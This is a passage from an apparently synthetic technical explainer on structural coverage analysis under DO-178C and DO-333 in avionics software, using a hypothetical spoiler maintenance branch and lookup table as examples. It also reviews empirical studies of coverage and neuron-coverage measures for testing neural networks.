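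An option may also depend on data that engineers load separately from the program, which DO-178C calls parameter data items. Pothon notes that engineers who verify a file of this data separately must check that its values are correct and that it contains no unintended elements. Otherwise a stray setting could switch on an option that engineers had treated as inactive.

### The spoiler branch resolved each way

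The spoiler team cannot resolve its gap just by adding a test, because no existing requirement specifies an expected result for code 4711. That leaves three legitimate choices.

The team might decide that technicians do need the shortcut, and write a derived requirement. After the safety assessment, the requirement also demands that the wheels carry weight, and the programmer changes the branch to match:

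```
if maintenance_code = 4711 and A then
    deploy spoilers
end if
```

Two new tests are enough for MC/DC on this decision, both using code 4711 with the system unarmed, one with weight on the wheels and one without. The existing test TFF, which has weight on the wheels but no maintenance code, supplies the third combination. The spoilers now stay down in flight even if the code reads 4711, as long as the weight signal is correct.

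Alternatively, the team can delete the branch. The program then goes back to a single decision, and the four original tests exercise all of it. Technicians have to raise the spoilers some other way, perhaps with ground equipment. Deletion is also a change to the program, so the team must work out what else it affects and repeat the relevant tests. This can be expensive late in a project, and a hurried deletion can introduce a new error.

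The team could also keep the shortcut as deactivated code. It would write a requirement for a maintenance configuration in which technicians fit a special plug that the software can detect. The branch would then run only with both the plug and code 4711. Engineers would test the branch with the plug fitted and confirm that code 4711 has no effect without it.

| Treatment | Coverage afterwards | Effect of code 4711 in flight |
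|---|---|---|
| Add a test written from the code (not permitted) | All four decision outcomes | Spoilers deploy |
| Copy the branch into a derived requirement without a proper safety assessment | All four decision outcomes | Spoilers deploy |
| Add a derived requirement that demands weight on the wheels | All four decision outcomes, and MC/DC | None, unless the weight signal is wrong |
| Remove the branch | Both outcomes of the one remaining decision | None |
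| Deactivate the branch | Three of four outcomes without the plug, the fourth with it | None, unless somebody leaves the plug fitted |

The dangerous treatments and the safe derived requirement all produce complete decision coverage. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the percentage alone whether the team resolved the gap properly, and has to read the explanation behind it.

### Components with more functions than the buyer wants

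A team that buys a component usually gets functions it does not need. NASA's software engineering handbook gives the example of an operating system that provides semaphores, which let tasks take turns using a shared resource. If a mission does not need them, the semaphore functions never run. The handbook says that reused libraries typically contain such extra functions, and that removing all the code that never runs is not always practical.

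Under DO-178C, an unused library function can count as deactivated code because it traces to a requirement, though often one the supplier wrote for its own product. The buyer then has to show that the aircraft program cannot call the function by accident. Some build tools avoid the problem by leaving out any function that nothing calls.

This approach depends on access to the supplier's requirements and code, which many suppliers do not provide. DO-178C no longer requires source code at level D, and Pothon says the main benefit of this change is that bought software is easier to use. At higher levels, a buyer may propose the product's service record as alternative evidence. Under the guidance, the buyer should consider which parts of the code were deactivated during that service, since flight hours with semaphores switched off, for example, provide no evidence about semaphores.

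Complex chips are harder still. A processor made for cars or phones may include graphics and networking circuits that an aircraft computer doesn't need. The buyer cannot delete them and rarely sees the design, so a backward trace is usually impossible. FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (AC 20-152A, 2022) sets objectives for this case. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* is the European counterpart and uses the same numbering for its objectives.

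A buyer must first decide whether the chip is complex, taking into account even the functions the buyer does not intend to use. A chip can be complex because it has several interacting parts, many modes of operation and configurable functions, or because it contains something advanced, such as several processor cores. The FAA considers it impractical to verify every possible configuration of a complex chip.

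The buyer therefore verifies only the intended use. If the chip supports a level A or B function, the buyer must also show that the unused functions do not compromise the integrity or availability of the used ones. Where the chip allows it, the guidance recommends switching off unused functions and verifying that this works. It also requires protection in case a critical configuration setting changes by accident. For example, if a setting keeps the network controller from writing to memory, the aircraft computer might check that setting regularly and restart the chip if it has changed.

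These objectives require evidence that each function cannot interfere. This is a weaker demand than a backward trace, which would require a reason for each function to exist, and it relies partly on experience. The FAA defines a complex device as mature when "the risk of an unintended function or misbehavior is low", and says the risk falls as more customers use the device and the maker documents its faults.

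Chip developers can also buy ready-made circuit designs to build into their own chips. The FAA asks them to write derived requirements for disabling the unused functions of such a design. Engineers can measure coverage on the code that describes a circuit, much as they do for software, but this may be impossible for the bought design. They may then use a safety-specific analysis instead, identifying the parts of the design that matter for safety and the design errors that could affect the aircraft. They add requirements, protective features or tests where nothing else limits the risk.

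### Proof in place of coverage

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with formal methods, which analyse a program mathematically. A proof can cover every possible input without running the program, so there may be no test runs to measure coverage from. Joyce explains in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that the result should be "at least as good as" the conventional approach, and highlights the supplement's guidance on avoiding undocumented code.

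Where proofs replace the tests, DO-333 replaces structural coverage with four demands:

1. The analysis must fully cover each requirement, and the team must justify every assumption it makes.
2. The set of requirements must be complete. For every input condition it must specify the output, and for every output it must specify the input conditions that produce it.
3. The code must contain no unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs.
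4. The team must look for extraneous and deactivated code by review or analysis, and resolve what it finds.

The spoiler program shows why completeness matters. Let $D$ mean that the spoilers deploy and $m$ be the maintenance code. With the original extra branch, the program computes

$$D = ((A \lor B) \land C) \lor (m = 4711),$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". Suppose the requirement states only that the spoilers must deploy after a landing with the system armed:

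$$((A \lor B) \land C) \Rightarrow D.$$

This is true of the program for every input, so the proof succeeds even though the maintenance branch is there. A complete requirement must also specify when the spoilers stay down:

$$D \Leftrightarrow ((A \lor B) \land C).$$

The proof now fails, and a suitable tool can report a counterexample, such as an aircraft in flight with $m = 4711$. The third demand would also expose the branch, because the deploy output depends on a maintenance code that is not in the requirement.

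Even a complete proof that one output is correct can miss unintended behavior in another. In the landing-gear program with the forgotten self-test, engineers could prove that the horn sounds exactly when it should, while an altitude of 1,234 feet still triggered the brakes. A dependency analysis would reveal the link from altitude to the brake command. Other code may affect no output and only waste processor time, so the team still has to trace the code to its requirements.

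DO-333 still requires engineers to test the program on the actual aircraft computer to check that the two work together. If they prove a property of the source code and want the proof to count for the compiled program, they must also show that the compiler preserved that property. They can avoid this step by analysing the processor instructions directly. FAS's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) is about how developers can claim credit for executable object code under DO-333.

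Developers need evidence that their proof tools work correctly. Pothon explains that DO-178C requires more of this evidence at levels A and B when developers also use a tool's results to justify dropping other checks. According to Military Embedded Systems, the lack of a general consensus on how to apply DO-333 is a major obstacle to its use. It reports that SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof, now has a detailed process that includes the replacement coverage objectives.

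Another obstacle has been the amount of expert work required, which AI is reducing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. That is about 33 lines per instruction, far more than people could write by hand for most projects.

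These proofs apply to the processor instructions themselves, so they do not depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly. Most of them show that the program has no memory errors for any input up to 64 megabytes. The spoiler program could pass such a check with its maintenance branch in place, because the branch raises the spoilers without misusing memory. Finding the branch would require a proof against a specification of when the spoilers should deploy. OpenNET reports one proof of this more demanding kind, in which Claude showed that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression method matches its published specification.

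Aircraft teams usually have to write such specifications themselves. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article from a company that sells verification services, argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and assumptions. For DO-333, the effort of proving the code may therefore fall much faster than the effort of writing requirements complete enough to rule out unintended functions.

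## How far full coverage supports a claim of no unintended function

A team that has reached full coverage and resolved every gap has some reason to believe its software does nothing unintended. The strength of that reason is hard to establish because companies seldom publish their test results, and most researchers have studied whether coverage helps find ordinary errors, a slightly different question.

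### Errors that coverage exposed in a satellite

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, tried the method on real aerospace software. HETE-2 was a small science satellite that MIT was building for NASA to observe gamma-ray bursts. Its attitude control software, about 6,000 lines of C, switched between ten modes, kept the satellite pointing in the right direction and controlled the unfolding of its solar paddles. A failure in this software could have ended the mission.

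The testers first wrote functional tests from the specification and ran them in a simulator that supplied the sun's direction, the magnetic field and the satellite's motion. They then measured MC/DC and wrote more tests for whatever the first set had not covered. An error found only in the second stage is therefore evidence that measuring coverage helps to find errors.

The functional tests found many errors by themselves. One was a rotation threshold a thousand times too large, a type of error that MC/DC can easily miss. The code these tests didn't run was mostly error handling, because very little went wrong in the simulations. For example, no sensor failed and the supply voltage stayed normal. Most, but not all, of the error-handling code worked when the testers ran it.

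The most important error concerned the paddles. An early version of the program stored their state as 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. A later version gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so "all deployed" became 15, but some lines still checked for 1. With its paddles deployed, the satellite would have steered using the mass distribution for stowed paddles. The two distributions are so similar that the simulated satellite behaved normally and the functional tests passed. Coverage analysis exposed the error because the check was never true.

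The extra tests also showed that an error on one sun sensor made the software discard the data from all the sun sensors. That was reasonable for a brief dropout, but not for a sensor that had failed permanently. Another test crashed the program by selecting a magnetometer that did not exist.

Some of the findings bear directly on unintended functions. Coverage analysis found an unspecified branch that switched the program from mode 2 straight to mode 8. An error involving the paddle variable kept the branch from ever running, so the functional tests did not reveal it. The analysis also found a limiting function that nothing called and the developers did not need, and several protective checks that the specification omitted, including those on the clock and the supply voltage. The protective checks were sensible, but under DO-178C each would have needed a derived requirement.

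Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 percent of the total testing time, or two-thirds of the time spent on the functional tests. MC/DC itself added little to this, because only 11 percent of the decisions had more than one condition.

This is better evidence for structural coverage in general than for MC/DC in particular. Only one problem needed MC/DC to find it, and that problem would have done no damage. Decision coverage could also have caught the paddle error, although Dupuy and Leveson attribute this to luck, because the code happened to use an "or" where it might have used an "and". They call their study one data point, and they did not try spending the same extra time on more functional tests, which might have found some of the same errors.

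### The same logic in short and long expressions

Splitting the spoiler logic into two lines lets weaker tests achieve full MC/DC. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2016) measured how much this matters in four real subsystems from the avionics maker Rockwell Collins. Two select the modes of a flight guidance system, and two manage what appears on the cockpit displays.

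The researchers produced each subsystem in two equivalent forms, one with many short expressions linked by intermediate variables and the other with a few long expressions that replaced most of those variables. For each form, a model checker, a program that searches all the states a system can reach, generated tests that achieved as much MC/DC as possible. The researchers reduced these tests to 100 smaller suites with the same coverage. They then made hundreds or thousands of copies of each subsystem, each with one small fault, and counted how many faults a typical suite detected from the outputs.

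| Subsystem | Tests, short form | Tests, long form | Faults found, short form | Faults found, long form | MC/DC that the short form's tests achieve on the long form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager 1 | 27 | 450 | 1.5% | 67.8% | 13% |
| Display manager 2 | 69 | 250 | 85.0% | 88.8% | 53% |
| Vertical guidance | 68 | 334 | 51.2% | 85.6% | 32% |
| Lateral guidance | 28 | 63 | 61.0% | 74.9% | 68% |

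In the first row, 27 tests with full MC/DC caught almost none of the faults. The spoiler logic shows how this can happen. Suppose the requirement called for both weight on the wheels and fast wheels, but the programmer typed "or" instead of "and". If one line computes "A or B" and the next combines the result with C, the tests TFF, FTF, FFT and TTT achieve MC/DC on each line, and all four pass. The fault changes the first line's result in TFF and FTF, but C is false in both, so the spoilers stay down. In the one-line version, MC/DC requires a test such as TFT, in which the spoilers wrongly deploy.

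The short form instead had a slight advantage when the tests checked every internal variable as well as the outputs. In the first display manager, its tests found 72 percent of the faults and the long form's found 68 percent. But a tester would have had to work out expected values for 576 variables instead of 7, which Gay and colleagues consider too much work to be practical.

The form of the code can also hide useless logic. In the lateral guidance subsystem, one condition could affect the result of its own short line, but no input let it affect the long expression that contained that line. Gay and colleagues describe the condition as dead code. A team that measured coverage only on the short form would have missed it.

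The researchers warn that developers have an economic incentive to "cheat" by splitting expressions, and recommend measuring MC/DC on the long form whichever form the team delivers. When run on the short form, the long form's tests reached at least 99 percent of the achievable coverage and found 75 to 91 percent of the faults.

These numbers probably make MC/DC look worse than it is under DO-178C, because the model checker built its tests from the code. A tester who starts from a requirement normally tries to make the system do something visible. In the slides *Scientific Certification*, Rushby warns that naive automatic generation can achieve MC/DC with very poor error detection, since the rule rests on the assumption that each test has a rational purpose. Requirements-based tests would likely have caught more than 1.5 percent of the faults in the first display manager, though coverage would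 have been 100 percent with either set of tests.

### Coverage and fault detection in ordinary software

Outside aviation, Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines, in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They drew 31,000 random subsets of the developers' own tests, measured the coverage of each, and counted how many artificial faults it detected. Among subsets with the same number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with fault detection. Stricter coverage measures, including one similar to MC/DC, predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage. They conclude that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but is a poor target.

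The conditions of this study differ greatly from those of aircraft software. Even the complete test suites of the five programs covered only 27 to 91 percent of statements, and 9 to 70 percent on the measure similar to MC/DC. The study therefore provides little evidence about the last few percent of coverage, where a DO-178C team does much of its investigating. Some earlier studies that Inozemtseva and Holmes review found that coverage helped only once it was very high.

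Rahul Gopinath and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion at the same conference. Across 250 Java projects, they found a strong correlation between statement coverage and fault detection, and the number of tests did not improve the prediction. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), with Holmes as a co-author, tried to resolve the contradiction in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*. They argue that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed, because developers raise coverage by adding tests, which makes comparing random test sets of equal size unrealistic.

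Chen and colleagues also looked at 231 real faults. Test sets with higher coverage were more likely to detect them, but those sets were also larger. They point out that this pattern alone is not enough to tell whether coverage leads to better tests or just to more of them. The difference matters to a company deciding how to spend its testing budget, though a regulator may not care much about it.

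None of these experiments on Java programs and avionics subsystems planted an unrequested function and checked whether coverage analysis found it. The artificial faults were small changes, such as a different operator or constant, to requested functions. The HETE-2 study comes closest because it found unrequested functions, but nobody knows how many it missed.

### The effect on the requirements

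Defenders of MC/DC can accept most of these results because they can argue that its main benefit is the detailed requirements it demands. Rushby's slides describe this as its real purpose, prefaced by "It has been said".

Suppose the spoiler requirement had been only to deploy the spoilers after landing. A tester would try a normal landing and a normal flight, and neither test would isolate wheel speed. The coverage report would show that gap. The team could not fill it with a test written from the code, so somebody would have to add the 72-knot rule to the requirements. Having to write the rule down would help even if the new test found no error, because the safety assessors could then ask whether 72 knots is the right figure and what happens if a wheel sensor fails.

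Rushby's 2011 paper gives three plausible intents behind the MC/DC objective: thorough testing, detailed requirements, and the absence of unreachable code. If a company proposes a substitute that tests the code just as thoroughly but does not force anyone to write better requirements, part of what makes the standard effective could be lost. Tests that a tool generates from the code also do not force anyone to write better requirements.

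The HETE-2 study gives this argument some support. Dupuy and Leveson found that coverage analysis was also very useful for checking whether the specification was complete. But the argument still rests mostly on engineering judgment. To test it properly, researchers would have to compare the requirements that similar teams write with and without a coverage rule.

The standard itself does little to settle what coverage is for. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed its implicit reasoning as a main argument that the software is safe because it satisfies its requirements, and a confidence argument that the evidence for the main argument is trustworthy. They put structural coverage in the confidence argument, and found that everything level A adds to level B belongs there too. On this reading, full MC/DC is a reason to trust the tests but does not directly establish that the software lacks unintended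 functions.

Holloway and Graydon often could not find out why a given objective was supposed to be sufficient. The committee's members agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but had little agreement about why. The official rationale, which Holloway quotes, is brief. It states that the committee "deemed" statement coverage satisfactory for level C, and describes MC/DC as a compromise based on three aircraft programs that had borrowed a technique for testing hardware logic.

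It is also not known how much safer MC/DC makes a program. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, points out that level B corresponds to a failure rate of around $10^{-7}$ per hour and level A to $10^{-9}$. Under DO-178B, the main difference in testing between the two levels is that level A requires MC/DC instead of decision coverage, and it is hard to see how that could make failures a hundred times rarer. Tests chosen for coverage do not reflect how often situations arise in flight, so they cannot measure a failure rate. Even tests that do can measure rates down to only about $10^{-4}$.

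Rushby's answer builds on an idea of Bev Littlewood's, which is to ask how likely the software is to be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it operates. The probability that it fails on a given occasion is then

$$P(\text{fails}) = P(\text{fails} \mid \text{perfect})\,P(\text{perfect}) + P(\text{fails} \mid \text{imperfect})\,P(\text{imperfect}).$$

Perfect software never fails, so the first term is zero. Even if imperfect software failed every time, the second term could be no larger than $P(\text{imperfect})$. Therefore

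$$P(\text{fails}) \le P(\text{imperfect}).$$

An unintended function that could cause a failure makes the software imperfect, even if it meets all its requirements. Coverage analysis can therefore lower the bound by making such functions less likely to survive. An assessor still has to judge by how much, because the formula does not quantify the effect of MC/DC.

The safety record does not show that full coverage rules out unintended functions. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been blamed on a software error. He credited this partly to the standard, but also to careful accident investigation, slow technical change and the experience of the companies involved. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The software was working as designed, and coverage analysis does not detect a dangerous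 design.

### A table with 256 entries

Splitting an expression weakens MC/DC, and moving the logic into a table can leave it with nothing to measure. Suppose the spoiler programmer combines the three conditions with five switches on a maintenance panel. That makes eight true-or-false inputs, which fit into one byte and have $2^8 = 256$ combinations. A table lists a spoiler angle for each combination, 0 degrees for down and 50 for up, and the program becomes a single line:

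```
spoiler_angle := angle_table[inputs]
```

A tester sets the inputs for an ordinary landing, with the maintenance switches off, and the spoilers rise to 50 degrees. This test runs the program's only statement, which contains no decision, so decision coverage and MC/DC require no further tests. Coverage is 100 percent by every measure in DO-178C, but 255 of the 256 entries are untested. Running all four original spoiler tests would still leave 252 untested.

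Now suppose that one entry, for an aircraft in flight with the five switches in a particular position, contains 50 when it should contain 0. This is the maintenance shortcut in the form of a table entry. MC/DC could expose the shortcut if it were written as a branch or an extra condition, but no level of coverage analysis detects it as a table entry, though it is just as dangerous. Coverage analysis can find an unintended function only if the function has its own piece of structure that the tests of the intended functions don't exercise. Holloway's preliminary list of claims about DO-178C includes the claim that structural coverage analysis identifies the unintended functions in the software. That claim should be limited to functions of this kind.

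Tracing the code would not help much either, since the line traces to a valid requirement. The definition of extraneous code includes data, so the team would have to deal with the entry if they found it, but someone would have to look for it. That is easy here because the requirement, "(A or B) and C", determines the value of every entry (50 for 96 of them and 0 for the other 160), so a short script could check them all. Testers could also try every combination, which would take less than three seconds at 100 tests a second.

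DO-178C addresses part of this problem by setting separate objectives for parameter data items, the separately loaded files. Holloway and Graydon list one objective that requires each such file to be correct and complete, and another that requires the team to verify it. The first applies even at level D, where the standard requires no structural coverage. At levels A and B, someone other than the file's developer must check the work on both objectives. If the spoiler table is in such a file, the engineers therefore have to check its values, even though one test ran the line that reads them.

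If the programmer compiles the same table into the program, there is no separate file and these objectives do not apply. The coverage report shows 100 percent after the first test, so the team depends on code reviews and requirements-based tests to find the bad entry. Checking values directly, wherever they are stored, works only if the requirements determine what each value should be. They do for the spoiler table, but not for the weights of a neural network, which is an extreme case of a program whose behaviour depends on its data.

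## Applying coverage measures to the neurons of a network

Code coverage is as uninformative for a neural network as for the spoiler table with 256 entries, because in both cases one test runs all the code, whatever the data contain. The network's calculation from input to output, called a forward pass, uses the same multiplications for every input.

The nearest thing to a decision is the activation function, a simple function applied to each sum. A common one, ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces negative numbers with zero. A programmer could write it as an "if", but all the neurons would share that line, so one input that produces a positive sum in one neuron and a negative sum in another would exercise both outcomes. The decision has only one condition, so that input would also complete MC/DC for it.

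In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage for 15 networks that read handwritten digits, classified photographs, steered cars or detected malware. Ten random inputs ran every line of the Python code for all 15 networks, and a single input was enough for most of them.

### Counting active neurons

A neuron is one unit in a layer. From the outputs $v_i$ of the previous layer, its weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$, it computes a sum $u$ and an output $v$:

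$$u = b + \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u).$$

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. Their measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ in at least one test. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of tests and $\text{out}(n,x)$ the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, then

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

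(The formula printed in their paper has "for all" in place of "for some", but their text makes clear that one test is enough.)

The ten inputs covered all the code but only 0.3 to 33 percent of the neurons. A neuron counted as covered if its output, scaled from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.75. Pei and colleagues took the gap between code and neuron coverage as evidence that neuron coverage better measures how thorough the tests are, but by itself the gap means only that neuron coverage is harder to satisfy.

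Neuron coverage treats an output of 0.76 and an output of 0.99 as the same. DeepGauge, a set of measures that Lei Ma and colleagues published in 2018, makes finer distinctions. Engineers first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$. For k-multisection coverage, they divide this range into $k$ equal sections $S_{n,1}, \dots, S_{n,k}$ and count the sections that the tests reach:

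$$\text{KMNC}(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \text{out}(n,x) \in S_{n,i} \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{k\,|N|}.$$

Boundary coverage instead counts outputs outside the training range. If $U$ is the set of neurons that some test pushes above $\text{high}_n$, and $L$ the set that some test pushes below $\text{low}_n$, then

$$\text{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2\,|N|}.$$

A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper side, $|U|/|N|$. Boundary coverage resembles the robustness tests in DO-178C because it rises when inputs produce abnormal activity. But 100 percent boundary coverage may be impossible, because a ReLU neuron whose lowest output in training was zero can never go below zero.

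### MC/DC for pairs of neurons

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC to networks by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. A neuron is "on" if its sum $u$ is zero or more, and "off" if it is negative.

Sign-sign coverage is the closest of their four measures to ordinary MC/DC. Two tests cover a pair of neurons $(a, b)$ in adjacent layers if $a$ and $b$ both switch between on and off from one test to the other, while every other neuron in $a$'s layer stays in the same state. Coverage is the share of all such pairs that the tests cover. The other three measures allow for changes in a neuron's value that do not switch it.

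| Measure | Earlier neuron $a$ | Other neurons in $a$'s layer | Later neuron $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Switches | None switches | Switches |
| Value-sign | Changes value without switching | None switches | Switches |
| Sign-value | Switches | None switches | Changes value without switching |
| Value-value | Changes value without switching | None switches | Changes value without switching |

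The developer decides how large a change in value must be to count. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required $b$ to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They describe these choices as experimental. They also allow $a$ and $b$ to be groups of neurons.

Sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage, but it does not isolate a cause the way MC/DC does, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Neurons $a$, $c$ and $d$ are in one layer, and neuron $b$ in the next layer has the sum $2a - 7c + d$.

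| Input | Output of $a$ | Output of $c$ | Output of $d$ | Sum in $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 (on) | 0 (on) | 0 (off) | 0.8 (on) |
| (0, −1) | 0 (off) | 2 (on) | 0 (off) | −14 (off) |

Only $a$ switches in the first layer, and $b$ also switches, so the two tests cover the pair $(a, b)$. But $b$ switches off because $c$ rises from 0 to 2, which contributes −14 to the sum. If only $a$ had changed, the sum would have been 0 and $b$ would have stayed on. A condition in a program that stays true has not changed, but a neuron can stay on while its output changes a great deal, so keeping the other neurons in the same state does not rule them out as the cause.

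Sun and colleagues tried the measures on ten small networks for reading digits, each with three to five hidden layers (those between the input and the output) of up to 99 neurons. The tests they generated reached 87 to 100 percent sign-sign coverage. Between 6 and 19 percent of the test pairs contained an adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that a person would give the same answer, although the network gives a different one.

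### A network with two hidden neurons

A toy network shows what all these measures can miss. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and $y$ must never exceed 1. A tester tries $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Each hidden neuron is active (its output is above zero) in one test and inactive in the other, so neuron coverage is 100 percent. Both tests pass, because $y = 1$ each time. But the input $(1,1)$ gives $y = 2$.

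Stricter measures do not help much. The table shows coverage of the two hidden neurons and, for sign-sign coverage, of the two pairs that connect them to $y$.

| Measure | Tests that achieve it | Largest $y$ in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |
| Multisection coverage with ten sections | (0.05, 0.95), (0.15, 0.85) and so on to (0.95, 0.05) | 1 |
| Sign-sign coverage | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | 1 |
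| Every combination of active and inactive neurons | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0), (0.4, 0.4) | 1 |

The ten tests for multisection coverage pass because the two inputs always add up to 1. Each neuron goes through its whole range, but the two are never high at the same time.

The sign-sign tests correspond to the MC/DC tests for "A or B", since $y$ is positive when either neuron is active. TF, FT and FF were enough for that decision, and they left out TT, which here is the combination that can break the requirement. (This treats an output of zero as inactive. Under the convention of Sun and colleagues, $y$ would never switch off. If the inputs could be negative, the tests $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ would give sign-value coverage instead, provided that a change of 1 in $y$ counts as large, and they would miss the fault too.)

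Boundary coverage would require an input such as $(1.2, 0)$, which pushes $h_1$ above its training range and makes $y$ equal 1.2. That test fails, but its input is not permitted, and it does not detect the case where two permitted values are too high together.

A network with $n$ neurons has up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive neurons, called activation patterns. The toy network has four. One of the digit-reading networks that Pei and colleagues tested has 268 neurons, which allows up to $2^{268} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{80}$ patterns. Some of these may not occur for any input, but nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the rest. Sun and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal, safety coverage, which requires one test per pattern, and conclude that it is computationally intractable.

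Even one test per activation pattern would not be enough, because each pattern contains infinitely many inputs. In the toy network, $(0.4, 0.4)$ and $(1,1)$ both activate the two neurons, but only $(1,1)$ breaks the requirement. For a decision in a program, by contrast, trying every combination of conditions leaves nothing untested.

Within one pattern, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear programming solver can find the largest $y$, which is 2, without testing points one by one. However, someone must specify that $y$ must not exceed 1, so this method finds violations of written requirements but not functions that are missing from them.

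### The first results

Pei and colleagues did not use neuron coverage only to grade tests. Their tool also generated tests, in these steps:

1. Take several networks trained for the same task, and an input that they all classify in the same way.
2. Pick one network at random, and one neuron that no test has activated yet.
3. Change the input in small steps that lower the chosen network's confidence in the shared answer, keep the other networks confident, and raise the neuron's output.
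4. Stop when the networks disagree, and save the input as a test.

The third step follows the gradient, the direction of change in the input that most quickly increases

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2\, \text{out}(n,x),$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is network $k$'s confidence in the shared answer $c$, $j$ is the chosen network, $n$ is the neuron, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each goal.

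The tool found thousands of disagreements between networks. In one, a steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. The networks' disagreement revealed this error, and it is unclear from the experiments how much the coverage goal contributed.

Pei and colleagues ran the tool on images of digits three times with the coverage goal and three times without it. The goal raised neuron coverage by only about one percentage point and produced tests that differed more from the original images, but the tool found 10 to 14 percent fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues consider this a good trade because many disagreements may have the same underlying cause.

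Full neuron coverage was also easy to reach. Starting from 6 to 35 inputs, the tool reached 100 percent coverage on every network in less than four minutes. For the image and steering networks, this figure excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. Sun and colleagues likewise note that a few ordinary training inputs can achieve full neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that corner-case behaviour can still appear after coverage reaches 100 percent. For a DO-178C team, reaching full coverage so quickly would be a warning that the measure can reveal little more.

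How quickly neuron coverage fills up depends on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured it for sets of 100 images on eight networks:

| Activation threshold | Average neuron coverage from 100 images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% |
| 0.2 | 22.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% |

The tests are the same in every row, but testing looks nearly complete in the first and barely begun in the last. Statement coverage has no threshold to set, because a statement either ran or did not. A threshold could support a claim about untested behaviour only if there were reason to believe that a neuron starts doing something different at that value.

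### Whether more coverage finds more errors

By 2019, researchers were questioning whether coverage measures helped these tools find errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the tools more likely found the errors because they searched for adversarial examples. The measures divide a network's activity into many small regions, and adversarial examples exist throughout them, so a tool that searches for such examples will find them with or without a coverage goal. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that coverage has only a limited correlation with a network's robustness.

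Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the connection on a larger scale. They took two standard methods for producing adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly across the neurons of a layer. By varying the strength of this term, they produced 2,095 test sets with different levels of coverage, containing more than 200,000 images. They then checked whether sets with higher coverage made the network err more often.

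They calculated 64 correlations, one for each combination of network, attack method and threshold. Only two were both strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images, and it often biased the tests towards a few of the network's possible answers. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65 percent without the extra term to 35 percent at its highest setting.

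Part of that fall may come from the method, since each image allows only a small change, and a change that serves two goals will probably serve each less well. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests. It is weaker evidence about collecting tests for other reasons and measuring their coverage afterwards, which is how DO-178C uses coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

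In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided generation of adversarial examples with methods that only follow the gradient. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, the coverage-guided method was less effective, and Yan and colleagues doubted that the existing coverage measures were useful for testing networks.

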